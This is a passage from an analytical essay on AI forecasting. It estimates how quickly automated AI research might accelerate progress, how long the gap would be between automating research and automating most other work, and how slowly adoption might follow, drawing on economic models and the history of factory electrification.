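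Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaged over three areas of AI research, the figures give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so returns are about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

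A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, doubling their number should less than double the pace. Lowering λ to 1 with the same returns doesn't change the result much, since the wait until progress is ten times as fast only grows from 17 months to about 23.

The returns matter much more. At Tadepalli's 1.07, again with λ at 1, a tenfold acceleration would take more than seven years and over fifty doublings, a quadrillionfold improvement in software. Chan and colleagues point out that returns must eventually drop below one as AI approaches physical limits, and that would probably happen long before the fiftieth doubling. So a tenfold acceleration could come within two years if returns are 1.4 and never come if they are 1.07, a difference well within the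 error of every estimate.

These calculations start from today's pace and leave out a jump in speed that could come with automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. An AI agent uses about half a million tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Even if λ were only 0.5, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 32 times as fast.

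A jump of this kind, like the tenfold speed-up that Ord describes, doesn't need returns above one. The next milestones could come quickly if they were close enough, even if progress then slowed with every doubling. I think this is a better argument for short intervals than the explosion is, but it depends on whether a thousand times as many researchers could find anything useful to do.

### Experiments need chips

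AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with a million AIs and kept the same chips, each AI could run a thousandth as many experiments as each researcher had, and the AIs would also need chips to run on.

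How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, so a company with spare trucks gains nothing from buying more. When the elasticity is above one, plenty of either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity for AI research in 2025 and got opposite answers depending on how they measured the computing input. When they counted all research computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could replace computing power fairly easily. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

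The dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more and more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test ideas near the scale of the best models, the experiments grow with those models. Chan and colleagues write that, on the available data, a software explosion isn't possible in the second case. More efficient training doesn't help by itself, because it cuts the compute needed for the experiments and for the models they are meant to improve by the same proportion.

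Past progress gives the objection some support. One study in Tadepalli's data accounts for a gain of about 6,900-fold in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, helps large models much more than small ones, so a researcher with only small experiments might have missed most of its value.

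Past estimates of the returns may also be too high because computing power was growing alongside research staff. Tadepalli's upper figure for growth in research effort, 1.15, includes computing power for experiments. Using it instead of 0.86 lowers the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and AI could improve these predictions. It could also look for approaches that need less computing power, or find improvements by reasoning alone. All of this is plausible, but nobody has estimated how much it would help. I give the objection about computing power more weight for a thousandfold increase in researchers than for a tenfold one, since a modest number of extra researchers could contribute by thinking harder about each experiment.

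Some research also has to happen in order, because a million researchers can't work at the same time on steps that depend on one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* addresses this problem. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested their equations on growth of a few percent a year, which is a poor guide to a workforce that grows a thousandfold. Training alone can take three months or more for a leading model, although companies can keep improving the model afterward without starting again.

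Companies could also use the money that better AI earns to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop, as well as how research in one sector helps others. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

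The six years are the time until the equations reach infinity, so any real milestone on the way would come earlier. But part of the loop runs through the wider economy, and Cunningham and colleagues expect such loops to be slower than the one inside AI research. The simulation is better evidence about growth over several years than about the first months after automation.

### Choosing better experiments

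Learning twice as much from each experiment is as useful to an AI as having twice as many chips. Better research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, could therefore make limited hardware less of a constraint. Forecasters used to guess how quickly AI's taste was improving, but in October 2026 two researchers published a direct measurement of part of it.

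In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for every model, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip within five days.

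For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same AI coder. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem as their baseline and compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since then.

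The quality of the models' final results shows no such acceleration. Measured against the experts' final results, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good answer, while the best answer they can reach is still improving at the old pace. Speed is valuable to a company short of chips, but a milestone such as outperforming top experts in every field may depend on finding better answers.

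The problems were also easier to work on than most research because each had a clear score that the models could check as they went. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the test didn't measure the models' ability to decide what is worth studying.

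None of the 540 classified submissions contained a truly new component. Most recent ones combined or adapted known methods, as did the human ones, and the experts invented nothing either. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI can't be original, and it provides no evidence that AI can be.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark covers some of what is missing. Anthropic collected 92 comparisons in which AI safety researchers judged which of two research proposals was better. Models did worse than human researchers at predicting these judgments. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss and revise their judgments. Even so, it would be rash to assume that AI is as good at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

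Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, though the figure has been rising.

That estimate doesn't include taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn add their results, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But this requires AI to direct every experiment and no research money to go to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, the acceleration is no longer self-sustaining once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Companies have recently spent about a third of their research budgets on staff and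 two thirds on computing power, so the acceleration would not sustain itself now but might after automation. That is consistent with slow acceleration up to the milestone and a short interval after it.

### Longer tasks and company reports

The other evidence from 2026 is more useful for estimating when research will be automated than for predicting what would follow. Chan and colleagues report that METR's time horizon doubled about every 7 months at first, and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take people several months.

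But the horizon requires only a 50% success rate, on tasks that a computer can usually score. In one large group of tasks that METR rated for sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work, such as unclear goals, the average task had about three. Very long tasks are also scarce. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people had successfully completed only five of them under timed conditions. An AI that handled all of these tasks might still need people to choose its projects.

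The companies' own reports have a similar gap, because they describe how much work AI does, which can be very different from how much faster the research goes. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. But if writing code took a third of researchers' time, automating all of it would make them at most 1.5 times as fast. And when OpenAI tested GPT-6 on debugging problems from its own research, the model failed some that experienced staff could solve in hours or days.

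A real acceleration inside a company might also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the chips, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would be rapid until that stage needed almost no chips. Training would then need half as many chips as before, and the spurt would end. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster, so extrapolating from early gains may overestimate later ones.

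Better data would settle some of this. Companies know how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how quickly their algorithms improve, but they publish little of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on the computing power used to run AI researchers.

### From the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI

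The AI Futures Project combines these considerations to forecast the time from the Automated Coder, its milestone for programming, to top-expert-dominating AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the project expects this to take 1.5 years at full speed.

Automated coding alone doesn't produce such a short interval in the project's model. METR (2026) explains that the model has a second phase, in which AI's research taste becomes superhuman and speeds up research further. The AI then runs fewer wasted experiments, so a company can make faster progress with the chips it has.

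Gan, who studies proposals to slow this period deliberately, uses a simpler model that makes it easier to see how much each part contributes. Computing power quadruples every year. By the end of the interval, research goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same amount of computing power. In Gan's illustration, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles its speed. Fitting these assumptions to an interval of 1.5 years and then removing them gives the following:

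| What speeds up research during the interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 years |
| More computing power only | 2.5 years |
| Better AI only | 2.6 years |
| Both | 1.5 years |

Feedback from better AI shortens the interval by about a year if chips keep arriving, and by about four years if they don't. Even with strong feedback, fixed hardware would make the interval more than a year longer than the project expects. These lengths come from the project's judgments about how fast research will go, so they aren't evidence that those judgments are right.

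The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, went from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in less than a year. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. In early 2026, the project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the expected interval hardly changed. The latest revision, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly again.

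The main criticism of the model is that its results depend heavily on settings that are hard to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 of them, compared with 8 in its alternative. One setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model avoids this problem but treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it does not estimate how long the next interval will last.

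That interval is most sensitive to how quickly taste improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's value with the faster rate they had measured, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone were enough to make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI is getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments. If AI is improving more slowly at choosing problems, the effect on the forecast will be smaller.

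## From AI research to most other work

Very few people do AI research for a living, and an AI that could do it without them might still be unable to run a sales team or negotiate a contract. There is therefore a further gap between automating AI research and AI being able to do nearly all other work. Its length depends on how much AI still needs in order to learn that work, and on how quickly AI improves in the meantime.

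Some tasks take far more computing power than others. Recognizing printed characters takes so little that computers could do it decades ago. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, assumes that replacing a worker on the hardest tasks takes a billion times as much computing power as on the easiest. Tasks also differ in how much data is available. The internet holds enormous amounts of code and mathematics but few records of how a good manager settles a dispute, and data about physical work can be expensive to collect.

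AI may also find a task harder to learn when the results take a long time to arrive. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, discusses this idea. Someone balancing a broom on one end knows within a second whether it is working, but the head of a company may wait months or years. If AI needed a lot of practice at such slow tasks, it could master programming long before it could run a company. Kokotajlo doubted that AI would need that much, and expected vast amounts of practice on short tasks, plus a little on long ones, to be enough.

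If all work needed about the same computing power, data and practice, AI would learn to do nearly all of it at about the same time. The more these requirements vary from one kind of work to another, the longer the interval between AI being able to do AI research and being able to do most other work.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson that puts this variation on a single scale, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

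He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and included the mental parts of physical jobs such as plumbing. A task counted if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority and there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. Both milestones therefore concern work that could be automated. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

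Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. One argument for a small gap is that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', so a modest increase in scale may make an enormous difference. An argument for a large gap is that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700 without coming close to doing the rest. AI could similarly use its memory and tirelessness to do 20% of today's tasks and still be far from doing them all.

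The next step is to work out how fast effective compute grows. For the largest training run, it is the product of three things:

Effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson first assumed that AI gave no help with research. On that assumption, effective compute grows about fivefold a year, slowing to 2.5-fold once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips they devote to a single training run. Growth averages about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years, so crossing the gap takes eight years.

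He then replaced this simple calculation with a fuller model:

| Version | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Fuller model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Fuller model, AI does more research as it improves | 5 years |
| Median over many combinations of inputs | 3 years |

The median is lower than the five-year figure partly because some combinations make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those cases, AI learns to do most research early and then uses that ability to learn everything else. The time from automated research to all cognitive work would be only part of the three years.

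A tenth of the simulations took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson's own estimate was wider, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

The model's dates, including its median of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive work, are now outdated because progress has been faster than assumed. If computing power quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, and efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, crossing Davidson's gap would take four years without any help from AI. Cotra has also shortened her timelines substantially since the 2023 debate, mainly because AI improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected.

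The calculation is easy to repeat for other gaps and growth rates:

| Growth in effective compute | Gap of one factor of ten | Gap of four | Gap of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | 2 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100-fold a year | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |

The last row represents a world where AI has greatly sped up its own development. Even so, moving from the top row to the bottom shortens the interval only fourfold, while varying the gap across Davidson's range changes it eightfold. This makes the interval hard to estimate, because researchers can measure how fast effective compute is growing but have only weak evidence about the gap.

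The size of the gap also depends on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. If it is easy, the gap must be small, since it can't exceed the total distance left. Companies would also still be using a small share of the world's chips when they started to cross the gap, so they could speed up by using more. If such AI is hard to build, the gap can be larger, and companies may have already used up the easy increases in spending by the time they reach it. In this model, people who expect powerful AI to arrive late should usually expect a longer interval too.

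The model assumes that people could have built AI of this kind with the ideas of 2020, given enough computing power. It leaves out data and the delays in putting AI to use. Erdil, the most skeptical participant in the 2023 debate, gave it a 50% chance of including all or most of what matters. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected it to take much longer.

### What Epoch AI's GATE model adds

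GATE extends Davidson's approach to the whole economy. In the model, AI does more tasks as effective compute grows. This raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to make people as well off as possible over time.

In the model's default settings, machines can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. Automating every task takes a training run of about 10^36.5 operations, almost eleven factors of ten above the largest run at the time. The share of tasks that machines can do starts to rise 45% of the way through those factors of ten and reaches 100% at the end, so the rise takes about six factors of ten. Over that range, each tenfold increase in effective compute makes another 15% of all tasks automatable.

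In the model, AI can also do harder tasks by reasoning for longer. By default, this has the same effect as increasing training by 2.5 orders of magnitude. It makes automation happen earlier but doesn't shorten the interval, because the gain is the same at the start and end. If effective compute grew tenfold every year from 2025, automation would start to rise after a little over two years and finish about six years later.

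Several assumptions can lengthen that interval:

- **The gap.** *GATE* allows it to be anywhere from 40% to 80% of the total distance, or about four to nine factors of ten. Since it is a share of the distance, raising the requirement for full automation also makes the gap wider.
- **Chip production.** Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs much more than expanding it slowly. A new chip factory typically takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years to build.
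- **The cost of running AI.** The hardest tasks need so much computing power that AI may be able to do them before there are enough chips to do them everywhere.
- **Investment.** Users can assume that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, or that investors doubt whether full automation is possible. Both assumptions reduce spending.

The default settings look least realistic on investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Adding investors' doubts and the lost value of research reduces the share to 15%, still far above actual spending. If the world invests less than the planner would, it will take longer to cross the same gap.

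The model also ignores AI's need for data, and it assumes that AI can replace people at physical work without robots. Both omissions make the interval look shorter than it is likely to be. GATE also leaves out the possibility of a software intelligence explosion of the kind many forecasters imagine, and this omission has the opposite effect.

In Epoch AI's model, the world could build up enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks, even with modest returns to research. This result depends on the assumption that enough effective compute can automate any task. The model is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting a date, and Epoch AI says the outputs aren't its own forecasts.

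### Why the last tasks hold back output

If AI could do 90% of all work but the remaining 10% proved hard to automate, the work left to people would limit total output, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. This is because tasks are often complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of another. A forecaster who cares about ability might still consider AI 90% of the way to doing all work.

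Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in a 2019 paper. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the three argued that bottlenecks might limit the effect of automation on growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

A small example shows how much the last tasks matter. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and the same number of people working on each. AI then makes nine of them free and unlimited. The table shows how many times larger total output can become, depending on how easily the tasks can stand in for one another:

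| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Workers stay in their old tasks | Everyone moves to the tenth task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no increase | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 34 times | 345 times |

If the tasks only work in fixed proportions and nobody can change jobs, making nine tenths of all work free achieves nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move, output can rise a hundredfold. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at the tenth task or become more numerous. (These figures leave out buildings, machines and land, which would also hold output back.)

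When workers can move, the limit follows a simple formula:

Largest possible output = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 30% of tasks can at most double output, and automating half can at most quadruple it. Halving the share left to people from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 100 times to 400. The gains therefore come late. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of these "weak links" have been automated. Two forecasters could agree that AI will be able to do half of all work by 2030 and still disagree by decades about when growth will speed up.

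Jones and Tonetti used US data to estimate how quickly that might happen. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. But most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. The estimates are rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses had automated each year.

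They then projected that US growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, they projected that incomes would become infinite around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion slow, but important milestones would come well before 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives a growth rate of 13% a year by 2040 for the fast scenario, enough to double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation.

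The natural reply to the bottleneck argument is that automated researchers would work on the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have strong incentives to improve whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives the reply some theoretical support with a model in which machines improve through data. In that model, an economy whose tasks are complements eventually becomes fully automated, though this could take a very long time.

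GATE also has weak links, but its results are very different from Jones and Tonetti's. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. When they added investors' doubts, the lost value of research and workers who couldn't change jobs to the model, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

Much of the difference comes from how fast automation spreads. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, workers can move, and the automated share rises from 10% to 30%. By the formula above, the limit on output rises by 65%. GATE's documentation cites an estimate that automation changed about 10% of the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. At that pace, the automated share would take 60 years to reach 30%, and the increase would add about 0.8% a year to growth. If it took two years, it would add about 29% a year.

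We therefore can't tell from weak links alone whether growth will be slow. Jones and Tonetti take the speed of automation from history, while GATE derives it from effective compute and an implausible amount of investment. Potlogea and Ho themselves think growth is extremely unlikely to reach the 23% that GATE predicts for 2027 under its default settings. The reply about automated researchers is strong if they can find ways for AI to learn the remaining tasks within a few years. Whether they can depends on how general their abilities are.

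### Must an AI researcher be good at everything?

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Part of the disagreement was about what kind of AI would automate research.

Cotra expected AI to be a specialist when it started to speed up research. She compared it to a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. Training would give AI excellent instincts for programming and machine learning, but it would still be much worse than people at picking up unfamiliar skills. People evolved to hunt on the savannah but can learn to run companies, and she leaned toward thinking that AI would lack this flexibility at that stage.

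Kokotajlo also thought a specialist was the most plausible outcome. He expected companies to use it to make research much faster fairly quickly, whereas Cotra thought its narrowness would cause many small problems. Even so, she expected the more flexible kind of AI to follow within a few years, because the specialist would do ordinary machine learning research that led to a better learner.

Erdil doubted that a specialist could get so far. He expected AI to lose its train of thought on long problems, struggle to debug complicated code and have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. An AI without these weaknesses would be good at much more than research.

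Their answers to a scenario written by Kokotajlo show the difference. Each gave a probability that AGI would arrive by 2027, assuming that events had reached a given stage:

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI companies are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
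| AI does practically all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's probability jumps from 30% to 95% at the last stage. He said he found it hard to imagine an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI lab and wasn't already AGI. But he had read the scenario as including the lab's work beyond research. If AI could do only the research, he would raise his estimate slightly or not at all, and he didn't expect to see such a system.

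Erdil, whose dates were by far the latest, expected one of the shortest intervals. Erdil put the effective compute needed to run a lab close to that needed for the hardest work, which would leave AI little to learn afterward. Cotra and Kokotajlo put the requirement for research lower. If the hardest remaining work needed 100 times as much effective compute as research, it would take another two years with effective compute growing tenfold a year, or one year if automated research raised that growth to a hundredfold.

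If AI can automate research without being generally capable, automated research may come sooner, but more work will remain for AI to learn afterward. Evidence of specialization can therefore support both an earlier date for automated research and a longer interval after it. This is an exception to the pattern in Davidson's model, where late dates and long intervals go together.

### Theorems and the economy in 2026

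Both sides have since been wrong about timing. Kokotajlo's scenario had AI doing nearly all the research at one company in early 2026 and reaching superintelligence by that autumn, which didn't happen. Erdil thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and AI reached that standard in less than two.

AI then advanced much further in mathematics. In the podcast *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. Researchers used AI to prove it in November 2026, and AI also proved other major theorems that year. Yet AI's measured effect on the economy was still small.

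This is good evidence that AI can gain different abilities at very different times. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because there is a huge written record to learn from, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Neither advantage applies to a manager's decisions. A forecaster who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have expected AI to do most office work before proving the Riemann hypothesis, since most people would find an accountant's job easier.

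AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking. If AI can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians couldn't and still fail at some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, as GPT-6 did, success in one demanding field is a poor guide to success in another. This fits both Cotra's picture of a specialist and Erdil's prediction that AI would be very good at some things and bizarrely weak at others.

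The small economic effect is weaker evidence. Mathematicians make up a tiny part of the workforce, and a proof from November could hardly have changed output by December. Under the bottleneck argument, gains should also be modest while people still do most tasks. And firms may be slow to use abilities AI already has, in which case the economic figures are a poor measure of how much AI still needs to learn.

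The theorems and economic figures don't test Erdil's main claim, because no company has reported an AI that can run a laboratory alone. The debate's participants agreed on a more useful test of generality. Developers would train an AI on some kinds of video game, such as platformers and point-and-click adventures, then give it a first-person shooter, a kind it hadn't trained on. Erdil said that if it became decent at the new game after about an hour of play, he would move substantially toward the others' shorter timelines. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be a substitute for this test, because an AI could do it after an enormous amount of practice at mathematics and still be slow to learn anything else.

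## From work AI can do to work AI does

An AI that could do nearly every job would change little until people put it to work. The adoption lag is the time between a technology being able to do a job and people widely using it for that job. If the lag is two years, a forecaster who expects most work to be automatable by 2032 should expect most of it to be automated by 2034. If AI spreads as slowly as electric motors did, that might not happen until about 2070.

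### From a demonstration to national output

The developers of an AI that decides insurance claims might first show that it can judge a set of old claims as well as an experienced assessor. Somebody then has to make it reliable. If a claim takes 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it handles only 82% of claims without a mistake. At 95% per step, the share falls to 36%.

Good test results can also mislead. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already caught.

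Next, a software company has to build a product around the AI, with access to the insurer's records, limits on what it may pay out and a log for auditors. The insurer then has to redesign the work and retrain its staff. Customers gain little if the AI decides a claim in a minute but a manager still takes a week to sign it.

The insurer must also settle who pays when the AI wrongly refuses a claim, and regulators and customers must accept the risk of such mistakes. National output rises noticeably only after many firms have done all this and the people they no longer need have found other productive work. Even then, tasks that AI can't do may limit output.

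AI could shorten some of these steps much more than others. It could write most of the product's code and rerun years of old claims overnight to find its own mistakes. But it can't make a five-year contract with an outsourcing company run out sooner. Insurers like to price a risk from a record of past losses, and that record takes time to build up and may be worth less each time a new model replaces the old one. With made-up numbers, the whole process might look like this:

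| Step | Years without AI's help | Years with it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the AI reliable | 2 | 0.5 |
| Building a product | 1 | 0.1 |
| Redesigning work and retraining staff | 4 | 2 |
| Settling liability and earning trust | 3 | 2.5 |
| Spreading to enough firms to affect output | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 9.1 |

Building the product ten times faster saves less than a year, while redesigning the work twice as fast saves two years. Real steps overlap, so both totals are probably too long, but most of this lag would remain even with an AI that is excellent at software.

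### Electric motors in factories

The best-known example of a long lag is the electrification of American factories. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, starts the story in 1881, when Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for electric lighting. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, supply the later figures:

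| Date | Electric share of the power driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Electricity therefore took almost four decades to provide half of the power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives a similar figure of 78% for 1929, about 45 years after the first factory used electric motors.

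The main reason for the wait was that owners already had factories built for steam power. In these factories, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners added electric motors to this system, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" brought some savings but left the building and the work largely unchanged.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, companies could build lighter, single-story factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. But the full benefit usually required a new factory, and scrapping an old one that still worked was rarely profitable.

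After 1914, utilities cut the real price of power substantially. At about the same time, the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise hourly wages, relative to other prices, by 50% to 70% over a decade. Firms could then afford new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s.

Electricity's effect on productivity was late and sudden. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital used, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Someone watching only the productivity statistics would have seen very little for almost forty years, and could easily have concluded that electricity didn't matter much.

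David warns against treating this history as a timetable for later technologies, because their spread depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has made yet. Price is one clear difference. Electricity became only 1.3% cheaper a year between 1892 and 1902, and 10% cheaper a year between 1912 and 1920. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. Firms can also reach AI through computers they already own. The wait for lower prices should therefore be much shorter for AI than it was for electricity, but the time needed to reorganize work may not be.

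### Whether lags have become shorter

Other technologies have taken decades to spread too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, falling by 4.3 years for every ten years later that a technology was invented, according to a summary of the working paper quoted by the Foresight Institute.

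That trend can't continue in a straight line. The average lag in the working paper was 47 years, so a straight line would reach zero for technologies invented about 110 years after a typical one in the sample. The lags also had a standard deviation of 39 years, which makes the average a poor guide to any single technology.

A more basic problem is that these lags measure when a technology arrives in a country. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separate a technology's arrival from how intensively people then use it. For AI, the arrival lag has almost disappeared, since people in most countries can try a new chatbot within days of its release. Intensity of use matters more for the automation of work.

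Evidence on the second lag is mixed. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* compares how much countries used each technology. The differences between countries shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. But this measures how quickly some countries catch up with others, and adoption could still be slow in the leading countries.

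David's comparison of motors and computers in the United States is more relevant to the question. Electricity took 25 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, while computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services that businesses get from their equipment. David thinks it fairer to count only the motors that drove tools and machines on the factory floor. Their share grew 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computers' share grew 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. On that measure, businesses adopted computers at about the same rate as factories had adopted motors eighty years earlier.

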